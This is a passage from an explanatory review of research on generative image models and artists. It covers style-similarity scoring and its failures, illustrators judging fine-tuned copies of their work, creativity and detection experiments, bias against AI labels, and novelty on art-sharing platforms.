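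To interpret the distances, we need to know how far apart the same vision model typically places two genuine works by one artist. If two real Grigorescus are usually 0.46 apart in composition, an imitation at 0.46 is as close to Grigorescu's work as another Grigorescu would be. We also need the typical distance between works by different artists, because if that is 0.46 too, the imitation's distance doesn't show that it resembles Grigorescu's work in particular. Dinu and colleagues could calculate both from the pictures they already have, since the originals make 36 pairs by the same artist and 594 by different artists.

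Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, calculated such a baseline for another vision model, using 1,645 public-domain works by 89 artists. Two works by the same artist were 0.50 apart on average if they used the same technique and 0.63 apart if they didn't, while works by different artists were more than 0.8 apart. We can't apply these figures to DINOv2, but they show that a distance of about 0.5 can be normal for two genuine works by one artist.

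Dinu and colleagues have a better argument, which doesn't depend on the scales. Across Gemini's imitations, the texture and composition distances correlated at only 0.29, so a picture that was close in texture was often not close in composition. This supports their broader point that no single number can describe style, but it doesn't show that the tools are bad at composition. For ChatGPT, the correlations between measures were also all stronger, from 0.54 to 0.60.

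A coincidence also led Dinu and colleagues to think that one measure, VGG19, agreed with the artists. They converted the artists' average grade for recognisable style into a distance, 1 − 3.58/10 = 0.642, which they noted was close to VGG19's 0.648 for the first imitation of each work. With Gemini, the artists' grade rose to 4.99, so the converted distance fell to 0.501, but the VGG19 distance rose to 0.699 for both imitations together.

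The two tools can be fairly compared on the same measure because the originals and the prompt were the same. Gemini's pictures were 15% closer to the originals than ChatGPT's in subject and concept, and the two tools were within 4% of each other on everything else. The artists may have recognised more of themselves in Gemini's pictures because it kept more of their subjects, which would fit Patkowitsch's complaint.

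### A similarity score built for style

None of those five models learned to recognise individual artists. In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained one to do so, the Contrastive Style Descriptor, which has since become a common way to score style imitation. They collected 511,921 pictures whose captions contained at least one of 3,840 style tags, such as an artist's name, a medium or a movement.

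The training had two parts. In one, the program flipped, rotated and resized each picture, and the network learned to give the altered versions similar embeddings. Ordinary vision models also train on versions with changed colours or added blur, which teaches them to ignore style, so Somepalli and colleagues left those changes out.

In the other part, the network learned to give similar embeddings to pictures with a tag in common. For a picture and another that shares one of its tags, the program calculates

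share = e^(s/0.1) / (the sum of e^(s/0.1) over all the pictures in the comparison)

where s is the cosine similarity, and then adjusts the network to make the share larger. Suppose a Monet has a similarity of 0.5 with another picture tagged "impressionism", 0.5 with a comic-book cover and 0.3 with a photograph. The share of the Impressionist picture is 148 / (148 + 148 + 20), or about 0.47. If training raises its similarity to 0.8 and the others stay the same, the share becomes 2,981 / (2,981 + 148 + 20), or about 0.95.

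Somepalli and colleagues tested the model on about 80,000 paintings by 1,119 artists. Given a painting, the model looked up the most similar one in a large reference set, and 64.6% of the time the match was by the same artist. The best rival model scored 59.4%, and chance would give 0.09%. Most of the model's mistakes were between artists in the same movement. It confused Monet with Alfred Sisley and Gustave Loiseau, and Picasso with Georges Braque.

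They also used it to test a generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1. For each of 96 artists, they averaged the embeddings of the artist's paintings and compared the average with pictures the generator made "in the style of" that artist. After looking through the results, they suggested that a similarity below 0.5 means the style is absent and that one above 0.8 strongly indicates its presence. Georges Seurat scored high, while Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy painter whose name was popular in prompts, scored low. They learned only afterwards that the training data for version 2.1 reportedly excluded Rutkowski's work. An older version, 1.4, could imitate him. This is good evidence that the score can detect large differences in how well a generator reproduces an artist's style.

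### When the score can't recognise the artist's own work

A fixed threshold assumes that a high score indicates one particular artist. Frochte devised a simple check of this assumption, called the discrimination gap, which needs no generated images at all:

gap = w − c

Here w is the median similarity between two different works by the artist, and c is the highest median similarity between the artist's works and those of any other single artist in the collection. If the gap is negative, the artist's works are typically more similar to another artist's than to one another.

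For the Japanese painter Kawanabe Kyōsai, w is 0.449. The closest other artist is Tōshūsai Sharaku, who designed woodblock prints of actors, and the median similarity between their works is 0.534. The gap is therefore 0.449 − 0.534 = −0.085. A generated picture that scores 0.5 against Kyōsai's works scores higher than a typical Kyōsai, but it may only look like a Sharaku.

The gap was negative for 20 of the 89 artists. That count is more reliable than the list of names, because the collection has only 10 to 27 works per artist and the 95% interval is entirely below zero for just three of the 20. In all three collections that Frochte examined, the failure rate was between 19% and 28% for 89 artists with ten works each. The rate rises in collections with more artists, because each extra artist is another possible rival.

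Frochte traces the failures to three causes. One is that some artists' works are so similar that they form a tight cluster, which ends up close to many other artists' more scattered work. Correcting for this crowding mostly fixes the problem, and it reduced failures from 12 to 4 when each work was scored against an artist's whole set. Another cause is technique, since an artist's oil paintings may be closer to other people's oil paintings than to the same artist's engravings. Comparing only works in the same technique helps.

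The overlap within a tradition is harder to remove. Isaac Levitan and Ivan Shishkin both painted Russian birch and pine forests, Levitan more loosely and Shishkin with botanical precision, but the score doesn't reflect this difference. Frochte suspects the training is partly responsible, because it treats any two pictures that share a tag as similar, including two by different artists of one movement. But other vision models have the same problem. CLIP failed for 14 artists, DINOv2 for 40 and the Contrastive Style Descriptor for 12. Both Dinu studies used DINOv2 to measure composition distances, which is another reason not to treat those distances as strong evidence about style.

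Frochte then tested images from four generators, including FLUX 3 and Nano Banana 2. The images imitated four artists with a clearly positive gap and four with a negative one. Each prompt named the artist and technique and described the subject of a real work. Frochte used the score to rank all 89 artists by their similarity to each image. The table shows how often the right artist came first.

| | Genuine works | Generated images |
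|---|---|---|
| Positive gap: Goya, Sharaku, Hals, Grimshaw | 23 of 24 | 88 of 95 |
| Negative gap: Levitan, Zurbarán, Kyōsai, Doré | 2 of 24 | 1 of 92 |

The score hardly ever matches genuine Levitans to Levitan, so it can't measure how well the generators imitate him. It matched 19 of the 24 generated Levitans to Shishkin, as expected from the gap. Levitan's low result in the right-hand column therefore doesn't show that the generators imitate him worse than Goya, whose result is high.

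A success doesn't always show that the tool copied the artist's own style, either. When Frochte removed Goya's name from the prompts and left only the technique and the subject, Goya still came first for all 18 pictures. All the Goyas in the collection are etchings, so the score reflected the technique. Frans Hals came first for 16 of 18 pictures with his name in the prompts and 10 without it, so in his case the name did make a difference.

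Fine-tuning did not solve the problem. Frochte adapted another generator, FLUX.1-dev, to Kyōsai's work and made 60 new pictures with it. Only 2 of them were closer to Kyōsai than to Sharaku by the ordinary score, compared with 44 by the corrected score. A low similarity score therefore shouldn't reassure an illustrator until someone has checked that the same measure can identify the illustrator's real work.

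### Guessing which artist the prompt named

Another test is whether one can tell from a picture alone which artist the user named. To study this, Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, generated 1.95 million pictures from prompts that named 110 artists. The simple prompts asked only for a subject in an artist's style. The complex ones came from real Midjourney users, with the artist's name swapped for each of the others in turn. In one, the user asked for the star sign Pisces as a cat, in the style of Alphonse Mucha but also as a hyper-realistic 3D render.

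For pictures from Stable Diffusion XL and a choice of 100 artists, the results were:

| Share of artists correctly identified | Simple prompts | Complex prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Best classifier trained on generated pictures | 76% | 41% |
| Contrastive Style Descriptor | 66% | 30% |
| Chance | 1% | 1% |

An artist's name in a prompt clearly affects the picture, but the rest of a long prompt weakens the effect. Adding more artists weakens it further, because each additional name changes the picture less than the one before. The effect also depends on the generator. On pictures from another model, PixArt-Σ, the best classifier scored 42% and 13%.

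However, Stable Diffusion XL seems to produce its own version of each artist's style, consistent enough to identify but some way from the original. Su and colleagues also trained one of their classifiers on the artists' real works instead of generated pictures. Its accuracy, averaged over simple and complex prompts, was 16.5%, compared with 43.9% for the version trained on generated pictures. If the generated imitations of Mucha, for example, looked just like his real work, the classifier trained on real works should have been much more accurate.

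In a sample of 10,000 Midjourney prompts, about 15% named one artist, 11% named several and 75% named none. Su and colleagues also tested two newer models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, and found that artists' names often had little or no effect and the pictures looked like photographs. The researchers suggest that the models' developers may have filtered the training data. The benchmark did not cover pictures from fine-tuned models, which such a filter wouldn't stop.

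### Four illustrators and their copies

In *Copying style, Extracting value*, Porquet, Wang and Chilton (2025) asked four professional illustrators in New York to try image models fine-tuned on their own work. The illustrators were aged 29 to 33, had 8 to 11 years' experience, and drew for magazines, advertisers and brands. With each illustrator's consent, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 30 images from that person's online portfolio. The illustrators then spent two to three hours generating pictures with their own models, using any prompts they liked and one that everyone had to try, "the last supper". The researchers interviewed them during and after the session, and also showed them pictures from the other participants' models.

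All four artists recognised elements of their work. One approved of the shadows under a figure's arms, and another noticed the folds in a shirt and a texture in the clouds that he often uses. They thought colour was one of the things the models did best. But none of them felt that these elements added up to their style. One said the model gets the proportions, the colours and some of the marks right, "but then it just chops them up so weirdly".

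The illustrators could often explain what had gone wrong. In two cases, the model had copied part of an illustrator's style without the reasoning behind it. One illustrator uses different textures for grass and rocks, and the model had blended them into a surface that could have been either. Another recognised a neon green from his own work but said he would never pair it with the colours around it.

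The artists also rejected the idea that style is something they add to a subject afterwards. When one illustrator was told at art school to draw a self-portrait, she drew herself holding herself in her hands, because she didn't know how to convey her style in just a face. When she prompted her model with the kind of scene she likes, such as a person asleep under an enormous flower, she saw the resemblance to her work more quickly than in pictures from the researchers' plain prompts. Another participant never draws animals, so she asked for a zoo. The result looked little like her work, though she joked that her own animals would be just as bad.

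This fits the finding by Ferrara and colleagues that naming an artist in a prompt brings the artist's usual subjects into the picture. Similarly, when Somepalli and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for dogs in the styles of various painters, it tended to reproduce the style better if the painter had a wide range of subjects. An illustrator known for one kind of scene may therefore be easy to copy in that kind of scene but hard to copy in others.

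Each illustrator was more likely to find the copies of a colleague's work convincing than the copies of their own. "They got him," one said of another participant's model. Two of them disagreed about the same pictures. The illustrator whose work the model had copied said the pictures lacked the care she takes in varying the thickness of a single line. A colleague, who said she didn't know that work very well, was shaken by how well the model had captured the brushwork. Participants who were close friends caught more of the small errors, such as a boot with the wrong sort of buckle.

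Porquet and colleagues explain this by familiarity, since people who know a style well notice more of what is missing. Vanity or self-interest could produce the same pattern, because people may not want to accept that a machine can do their job. The friends had less at stake and were still more discerning, which favours familiarity, but four people are too few to settle the question. A larger study could test who can really see a difference by asking authors, friends and strangers to pick the genuine work out of a mixed set.

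### Why a client may accept what the artist rejects

A client is usually in the same position as the colleague who didn't know the work very well. Suppose an illustrator checks a copy of her style for ten things and finds only four of them right, so she considers the copy a failure. A client who needs a banner checks only the palette, texture and shading. If those are among the four, the client is right to accept the copy, even though the illustrator is also right that it fails by her standard.

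Most people are also not very good at this kind of comparison. In a small survey by Somepalli and colleagues, 30 untrained people saw a picture and were asked which of four others was by the same artist. All but one of the vision models did better. A buyer who can't reliably tell two artists apart is unlikely to notice that a copy lacks the artist's way of varying a line.

Porquet and colleagues describe style as a "boundary object", sociologists' term for something that different groups recognise but use for different purposes. The illustrators see style as a way of working that has to change with each subject, while a client may see it as a look to order more of. One participant had a client who wanted about 30 images plus animation in two weeks. The client pointed to one of the participant's drawings, of a city, and asked for the same thing with a close-up of a train. The participant described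 this as "kind of prompting me like an AI". But she would have had to draw the train quite differently to give it the same feeling.

Clients were already copying artists' styles before image generators existed. Design studios collect pictures on moodboards, often without the artists' names, and have their own staff draw something similar for less than a freelancer would charge. Porquet and colleagues therefore see the fine-tuned model more as a way for clients to cut costs than as a tool for creative people.

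The argument is plausible, but the study interviewed no clients, so everything it reports about them comes from the illustrators. All four illustrators said they weren't worried that such models would replace them. One argued that people with good taste would know better than to use AI. Another said that a model can only reproduce what somebody has already done, while her own work changes whenever a brief forces her to try something unfamiliar. That is a good reason to think a model won't develop her style for her, but she could still lose clients who want last year's look again, because they don't need her style to develop.

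The study may also have missed the illustrators whom a good copy would have troubled most. The researchers approached seven illustrators, and three refused. One wasn't interested, and the other two said it would be too confronting to see a machine easily reproduce their life's work. The lead researcher has worked as an illustrator and states that the research aims to support freelance artists. That helped win the participants' trust, but it may also have affected which of their remarks the researchers focused on most.

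The study also used an old model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, which dates from 2022 and was well behind the best tools by the time the study appeared in 2025. Porquet and colleagues say that the illustrators objected to the idea of separating style from content, not to the quality of the pictures. That probably holds for the remarks about taste and growth. It is less convincing for the complaints about chopped-up figures and a texture that was neither grass nor rock, because a better model might get those right. The artists in the Dinu studies gave Gemini 1.41 points more than ChatGPT for recognisable style, and both tools had only one picture at a time to work from. A 2026 model fine-tuned on the same 30 portfolio images could well produce copies that even the illustrators would find harder to dismiss.

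## Experiments on originality and on how viewers judge AI images

A picture that copies nobody's style can still be unoriginal. To measure originality, researchers have given people and image generators the same task and asked judges to compare the results. In other experiments, viewers try to spot AI images, choose the pictures they prefer, or rate the same picture under different labels. These experiments are more relevant to whether artists lose work than to originality, because an AI image can replace an illustrator's only if people accept it.

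### Drawing what a few lines suggest

Rondini, Alvarez‐Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity*, tested how well people and an image generator could turn an abstract shape, such as two lines or a semicircle, into a picture. They recruited 27 young visual artists, who had practised for six years on average, and 26 people who weren't artists. Participants looked at each of 12 shapes for 45 seconds, listed the pictures that came to mind, and chose one to draw. They had up to two minutes to draw it on a sheet that already showed the shape.

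The researchers made the AI drawings with Stable Diffusion XL, which they fine-tuned on the participants' drawings so that it would produce similar pencil sketches. They gave it the same shapes to build on. In the guided version, the prompt was "Children monochromatic [idea] drawing", and a program filled in one of the participants' ideas at random, such as a whale or a camping tent. The unguided version used the same prompt without an idea.

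Then 255 online raters judged 1,000 drawings without knowing where they came from. They rated each drawing from 1 to 7 for liking, vividness, originality, aesthetics and curiosity, and the researchers combined these ratings into a single creativity score. The artists scored 0.35 higher than the non-artists, 0.43 higher than guided AI and 0.83 higher than unguided AI. The non-artists scored only 0.07 higher than guided AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, although the raters found the non-artists' drawings significantly more original.

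So a one- or two-word idea from a human improved the AI drawings by 0.40, more than the artists' lead over the non-artists. Rondini told Nautilus that this was a surprise, adding, "I would've liked to see more of a gap".

All the drawings looked like quick pencil sketches, so the AI images couldn't score higher for lighting or finish, and the comparison was closer to one of ideas. But the AI was at a disadvantage. Participants could choose the best idea on their list, while the guided model was given one at random. The unguided model was given no idea, and Stable Diffusion XL can't examine a shape and suggest what it might be, as an assistant such as ChatGPT can before it makes an image. Rondini and colleagues conclude that present "GenAI models cannot be regarded as autonomous creative agents", but they tested only one image model, from 2023. They left out newer commercial systems because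 they couldn't fine-tune them to draw in the same manner.

The creativity score also reflects more than originality. The five ratings were so closely correlated that a single dimension accounted for about 85% of their variation, and raters who liked a drawing usually called it original too. A two-minute pencil drawing also can't show who is capable of artistic innovation.

The researchers also had GPT-4o rate the drawings. Its originality scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with the human ones, and overall it scored human and AI drawings about equally. When each request included four example drawings with human ratings, the correlations rose to between 0.57 and 0.68. These results are a reason to check a chatbot's originality scores against people's before relying on them.

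### The same generator in different hands

If a human idea helps that much, artists might get more out of a generator than other people do. *Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 50 professional artists, active for 22 years on average, and 49 laypeople with similar levels of education. Everyone used Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, a fast version of the same model, with a limit of two minutes and 30 words per prompt.

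The participants saw eight reference pictures. For four of them, they had to write a prompt that would copy the picture as closely as possible. For the other four, they had to make a picture as different from the original as possible, but the prompt had to start with set words from the original's description. If the original showed a car, for example, the prompt might have to start with "A photo of a gray classic Mini Cooper".

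The researchers scored the results by the cosine similarity between CLIP embeddings. In the copying task, the artists' pictures scored about 0.90 for similarity to the original, and the laypeople's scored 0.03 lower. In the other task, where a lower score is better, the artists' pictures scored about 0.82 and the laypeople's 0.02 higher. Both differences were statistically significant but small. Whether a participant was an artist explained about 3% of the variation in the copying task and 1% in the other.

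GPT-4o also wrote prompts for the same generator. It copied about as well as the artists did, and in the other task its pictures were 0.05 further from the original than theirs. People still produced the best individual results, and GPT-4o's pictures were more alike than the artists'. But GPT-4o's overall performance suggests that a language model can supply some of the ideas that Stable Diffusion XL lacked in the drawing experiment.

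However, distance from one reference picture is a very narrow kind of novelty. A photo of a Mini Cooper completely hidden by snow might score well, but it would hardly be a new way of making pictures. The measure has some value, since prompts full of random words scored worse on average than the participants' own, but nobody judged whether the pictures were any good.

The experiment is also a poor test of the argument that people innovate by selecting from a generator's output, as Bennett Miller did. Participants chose from four versions of each picture, and the artists chose no better than the laypeople. But the versions had an average similarity of more than 0.9 to one another, so participants had little variation to choose from.

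The small gap is bad news for artists who hope to make a living by writing prompts for clients, because a client who already has a picture to imitate can get nearly the same result without them. But most commissions involve deciding what the picture should show, and here the researchers had already decided that. The 30-word limit also gave artists little chance to use their 22 years of experience. Records from art platforms can follow artists for months, so they better show what artists do with the tools.

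### More creative adverts, but not more useful ones

Commercial illustration has to serve a purpose as well as look new. In *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to design social media adverts for a university research group. Most were under 30, and all had done some graphic design, but the researchers didn't specifically recruit professionals. Each person designed for 25 minutes with ChatGPT, which used the DALL-E 3 image model, and for 25 minutes without AI. Half used AI first.

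This produced 105 usable adverts. Five members of the research group, acting as clients, rated all of them, and 155 online volunteers rated ten each. Neither group knew which adverts had involved AI. The table shows the estimated effect of using AI on each rating, in the units of the researchers' statistical model. A positive number means the AI-assisted adverts got higher ratings.

| Rating | Clients | Volunteers |
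|---|---|---|
| Creative | +0.81 | +0.90 |
| Weird | +1.30 | +0.66 |
| Visually appealing | +0.26 (not significant) | +0.45 |
| Useful | +0.02 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Represents the organisation | −0.19 (not significant) | not asked |

Both groups thought the AI-assisted adverts were more creative and much weirder, but no more useful. The clients praised the bright colours and eye-catching compositions but complained about clutter and illegible text. When the designers were asked to name their best advert, 17 chose one they had made with AI and 19 chose one they had made without it.

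The study estimated that AI had zero effect on the clients' ratings of usefulness, but given the margin of error, the true effect could be anywhere from about −0.3 to +0.3. A large gain is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

"Useful" also meant only that people expected the advert to work. The clients predicted how well it would perform in a campaign, and the volunteers said whether they would click on it, but nobody measured actual clicks. The complaints about text may also be out of date, though newer models can still produce a cluttered advert.

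Fu and colleagues treat the higher ratings for weirdness as evidence of novelty, but an image can be weird without being innovative. An advert full of cute robots may look unusual beside a plain one without adding anything new to advertising. The results support a more modest claim about innovation, that an inexperienced designer can quickly make something that looks fresher.

Even if AI doesn't make adverts more useful, clients would have a reason to switch to it if its adverts were equally useful and cheaper. The experiment couldn't test whether AI adverts are cheaper to make, because everyone had the same 25 minutes, with or without AI. It also didn't compare AI with an illustrator's work. Participants without AI could search the internet for stock icons and pictures, so in some cases the comparison was between AI images and stock images.

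Using ChatGPT didn't make the participants themselves more creative overall. After each session, they listed unusual uses for everyday objects, a standard test of creative thinking, and their results were similar both times. The 12 people who had never used AI for design listed more uses after the AI session, an average of 14.3 compared with 12.5, but the group was small and this was one of several comparisons.

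### What happens when nobody steers

In most of these experiments, people chose the subject or corrected the results. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) removed people from the process in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*. Stable Diffusion XL made a picture from a prompt, and another model, LLaVA, described the picture in at most 50 words. The description became the next prompt. This loop ran for 100 rounds.

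The researchers started from 100 very different prompts and ran each one at seven settings of randomness, making 700 loops. In one loop, the prompt described a prime minister poring over strategy documents before a military action. The images went from a man who might be a politician to people reading in a library, then a grander library, and finally a luxurious room with a red colour scheme.

Hintze and colleagues grouped the 700 final descriptions by similarity and found 12 motifs, including stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night. They call the results "visual elevator music". With more randomness, the pictures changed more from round to round but still ended up among the same motifs. The researchers also tried every combination of four image generators and four captioning models, and these loops settled on groups of similar images as well.

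The number 12 is less certain than it looks, because the grouping method puts every description in some group, and the researchers chose the number of groups by finding the point where adding more made little improvement. Some groups are also broad. "Domestic scenes and food" could cover thousands of different pictures, so the claim that all 700 loops reached "nearly identical visuals" goes too far. The evidence that the images drifted away from their original subjects is much stronger.

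Much of that drift may also come from the descriptions. The captioning model was told to describe each picture in "vivid, artistic terms", and over 100 rounds that instruction could easily turn an ordinary building into a palace. In the test with different models, the choice of captioning model explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the descriptions changed at each step, compared with 0.2% for the choice of image generator.

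Hintze and colleagues compare the loops with experiments in which people pass a story or picture along a chain. Each person reproduces it from memory, and it drifts towards what people already expect. In *Resisting epistemic loss in AI image generation*, Safir, Blackwell and Debnath (2026) accept the main finding but call this comparison "myopic". They put more weight on the training data, which heavily over-represents Western and commercial pictures, and point out that people can deliberately look for information beyond what they know.

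In earlier work, Safir and others had used DALL-E 3 to try to reproduce paintings by S. M. Sultan, a Bangladeshi artist who depicted the rural poor. The model misrepresented everyday things such as the *boti*, a kitchen blade, and the *lungi*, a wrapped garment. Detailed prompts, prompts in the local language and help from ChatGPT did not solve the problem. Image generators may therefore be less useful to an artist who wants to explore a tradition like this one than to somebody who wants a picture of a Gothic cathedral.

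Neither finding shows that AI images can't be innovative. Most people don't let a generator run for 100 rounds without checking the results, and a user can reject a lighthouse and ask for something else. But the loop results are consistent with the drawing experiment, in which the AI did worst without a human idea. In both, any originality in the pictures depended heavily on people's ideas. Both relied mainly on Stable Diffusion XL, so they don't show how much a system that plans its pictures would need people.

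### Can viewers tell which pictures are AI images?

In autumn 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander posted 50 pictures and asked readers which ones a human had made. The set contained 24 well-regarded human works, from fifteenth-century panel paintings to recent digital illustrations, and 26 AI images from people who make AI art. More than 11,000 people took the test. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), which reanalysed the answers, reports a median score of 60%, when guessing would give 50%.

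Other researchers have found that viewers are slightly better than chance, or no better, at telling AI pictures from human ones. But in the test by Asperti and colleagues, people mistook only about 28% of the AI pictures for human work. These results needn't conflict, because a detection score depends heavily on which pictures the organisers choose.

Suppose a generator makes 100 pictures, and 90 have an obvious fault, such as a hand with six fingers. Viewers spot every fault and guess when they can't see one. If they see all 100 pictures, they identify the 90 faulty ones and about 5 of the other 10 by luck, so they score about 95%. If the organiser shows them only the 10 faultless pictures, they score about 50%. The first test measures how recognisable the generator's typical output is, and the second measures how well somebody can fool people after discarding the failures.

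The second kind of test, which leaves out failed images, is often the more relevant one for displacement because a client or designer can also discard failures. None of these tests used the image generators of late 2026, which have fewer obvious faults. Viewers today would probably find AI images harder to detect, but we can't estimate how much harder from the old scores.

Alexander also asked people to name their favourite picture, and the two most popular were both AI images. Chen and colleagues found that people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to think a human had made a picture if it was their favourite. This comparison adjusts for some pictures looking more human than others and some people answering "human" more often. The link was positive for all 50 pictures and about equally strong for AI and human ones.

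People may enjoy a picture more because they think a human made it, or they may think a human made it because they enjoy it. Alexander's test can't separate these explanations, partly because people named their favourite only after judging all the pictures. Chen and colleagues found a similar link in an experiment where people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. The order of the questions therefore can't fully explain the link, but people may still have suspected who wrote a poem while reading it.

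Even people with a low opinion of AI art often liked it when they didn't recognise it. AI images made up 47% of favourites among people with the most negative opinion and 60% among those with the most positive. In every opinion group, at least a third of people chose an AI image they believed was human-made. Illustrators therefore can't rely on the public's stated dislike of AI art to protect them if nobody says how a picture was made.

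### Preferences without a label

van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025), in *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, compared 50 paintings by well-known artists with 50 DALL-E 2 images in similar styles. They showed the pictures in pairs, usually to university students. One group of 127 people chose the picture they liked more, without knowing that AI was involved. Another group of 137 tried to pick out the AI image.

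The first group preferred the AI images, with an effect size of 0.48. The effect size is the average distance from an even split, divided by how much the participants' scores varied. If the scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, for example, an effect size of 0.48 would mean that people chose the AI image 54.8% of the time. The second group detected the AI images better than chance, with an effect size of 0.31. The AI images that people liked most also tended to be the easiest to detect, so looking like AI was not a disadvantage when nobody mentioned AI to the viewers.

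The selection of images favoured DALL-E 2, so this result doesn't mean that it painted better than Monet. The researchers used lesser-known paintings so that participants wouldn't recognise them, but picked AI images that represented each artist's style well and removed clear outliers. They also showed every picture at 200 by 200 pixels, which hides both brushwork and small mistakes. A newer model might do better, but selecting images this way would still be unfair.

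Other experiments have given the opposite result. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues suggest in *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* that the results may conflict because only some researchers ask people to compare works. This can't be the whole explanation, because van Hees and colleagues also asked people to compare works and found a preference for AI.

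The choice of pictures probably matters more. Images from an early generator beat minor works by famous painters, but in the experiment by Rondini and colleagues, images from a later one lost to two-minute pencil sketches by young artists. These results don't show that people generally prefer either AI or human images.

A preference for AI images doesn't support the innovation claim either. Van Hees and colleagues asked for pictures in established styles such as Impressionism, and viewers may have liked them because the styles were familiar. The preference is more relevant to whether AI displaces artists, because it shows that some AI images were already pleasing enough in 2022 to compete with human work where nobody asks who made the picture, such as on a greeting card or in a hotel corridor.

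### What an AI label changes

In a typical label experiment, everyone sees the same images, but researchers tell some people that AI made them and others that a human did. The review *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* also describes a version in which people see the images with and without information about the maker. Since the picture stays the same, any difference in how people judge it must come from what they believe about it.

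*Defending humankind* (2023) reports four experiments with 1,708 people. Participants liked the same artwork less when it was labeled as AI-made, because they saw it as less creative and felt less awe.

*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) pooled the results of experiments like these in a meta-analysis. An AI label had a moderate negative effect on judgements about meaning, such as how profound or skilful a work was, across 26 studies. It had small negative effects on feelings and liking, across 27 studies, and on judgements of visual qualities such as colour, across only six.

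According to Dolan's (2026) news report, *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, people rated basic features such as colour and shape less favourably if they believed AI had made the picture. But people who call a picture less colourful don't necessarily see duller colours. They may just be giving lower marks to a picture they dislike.

The experiments in the meta-analysis were published between January 2017 and September 2024. The age of the generators matters less than in a detection test, because the experiments compare how viewers judge the same picture under two labels. But public opinion may have changed since, especially now that billions of AI images appear every week.

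The results also varied a lot between studies. The bias was stronger among older people than younger people, and in online experiments than in laboratories or galleries. De Rooij thinks the age difference signals a generational shift, and told Dolan that resistance to AI art may fade as resistance to photography did. A difference between age groups at one time can't show whether it will, because today's 20-year-olds could become less tolerant of AI art as they get older or if they start losing work to it.

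De Rooij adds that many experiments presented AI as an artist working on its own. Most artists who use AI treat it as a material, and a label such as "made by a painter who used AI for the background" might provoke a milder reaction. These results are therefore better evidence of how people react to pictures they credit to a machine than of how they would treat an artist who openly uses AI.

Blind ratings of AI art are subjective, although *Where does the bias begin?* contrasts the "objectively high quality" of AI art in blind evaluations with people's subjective bias against it. Blind ratings show what people like when they don't know who made a picture, and knowing who made it is part of what many people value in art. Someone who likes a child's drawing less after learning that an adult drew it hasn't made a mistake about the drawing.

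### From liking to paying

Chen and colleagues report that AI labels have also lowered people's ratings of what a painting is worth. But people don't spend money when they rate paintings in an experiment, and whether a lower rating would change what they buy depends on the prices.

The portrait customer came out $145 ahead with a $5 AI picture and $100 ahead with an artist's at $200. If the customer first saw the AI picture without a label, learning that AI made it would have to reduce its value by more than 30%, from $150 to below $105, before the customer chose the artist instead. If the artist charged $160, a reduction of just over 3% would be enough. A small bias can therefore decide a sale when the two options are nearly equal, but it has little effect when AI has a large price advantage. Only records of actual purchases can show how often each case arises.

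A customer who types the prompt knows that AI made the picture, so the $150 already reflects any dislike of AI. The label matters more when the customer has an audience. A publisher may be happy with an AI cover but worry that readers will object, which gives it a reason either to hire an illustrator or to avoid disclosing that AI made the cover. As Chen and colleagues point out, art outside the laboratory rarely comes with a label that people can trust, so even buyers who would pay extra for human work may be unable to identify it.

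## Whether artists who adopt AI make more novel work

Researchers can use art-sharing sites to compare how novel artists' published pictures are before and after they start using AI.

### Before and after the first AI picture

*Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (Zhou and Lee, 2024) was the first large study of this kind. Zhou and Lee collected over 4 million works by more than 50,000 users of one large art-sharing site. About 5,800 of them had adopted AI. Zhou and Lee identified adopters by words such as "Midjourney" in the titles and tags of their works, or by their posts in communities for AI art. They counted the first such post as the time of adoption.

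The researchers then used difference-in-differences to compare adopters with users who hadn't adopted AI at that point. The average adopter posted about 7 extra pictures in the month of adoption and 15 extra the next month. The increase later settled at about 25%, according to the Digital Business Institute's *Generative AI, Human Creativity and Art*, a summary from the researchers' own university.

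Part of the early jump may come from how the study defines adoption. An artist can only be recorded as adopting AI in a month when they post something, while a non-adopter may post nothing in that month. This difference can't easily explain an increase that lasts for months.

Adopters' pictures also became more popular. Before adoption, about 2% of views led the viewer to mark the picture as a favourite. By the sixth month this had risen to 3%, which is the 50% increase in "value" that Zhou and Lee report.

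### Content novelty and visual novelty

Zhou and Lee measured the novelty of what a picture shows (content novelty) and of how it looks (visual novelty). For content novelty, they used a vision model called BLIP-2 to write a short description of each picture, and a language model to turn the description into an embedding. For visual novelty, they used DINOv2 to make an embedding of the picture itself.

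In each case, the score is the cosine distance between a new picture and earlier ones. The comparison set started with works posted before April 2022, and each month's pictures were added before the next month's were scored.

After artists adopted AI, the average content and visual novelty of their work fell compared with non-adopters. Peak visual novelty also fell. Peak content novelty rose, but the increase was only marginally significant.

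The average is a distance from all the earlier pictures rather than the closest one, which makes it an odd measure of newness. Suppose a site has 999 portraits and one picture of a whale in a teapot. A second whale in a teapot gets a high score because it is far from 999 of the 1,000 earlier pictures, even though somebody has already had the idea, while a portrait with a fresh idea gets a low score. Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026), in *One Tool, One Taste?*, call this kind of distance atypicality, to distinguish it from novelty, which depends on what came before. The falling average therefore means that adopters' pictures became more like the kinds the site already had in large numbers.

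Zhou and Lee discuss "peak" (maximum) novelty as the novelty of the most unusual work, so a rise would mean that the most unusual pictures had become even more unusual. In their methods section, however, they describe a maximum for each picture, which is its distance from the least similar earlier one. That would be a much weaker measure, since almost any picture is very different from some earlier one.

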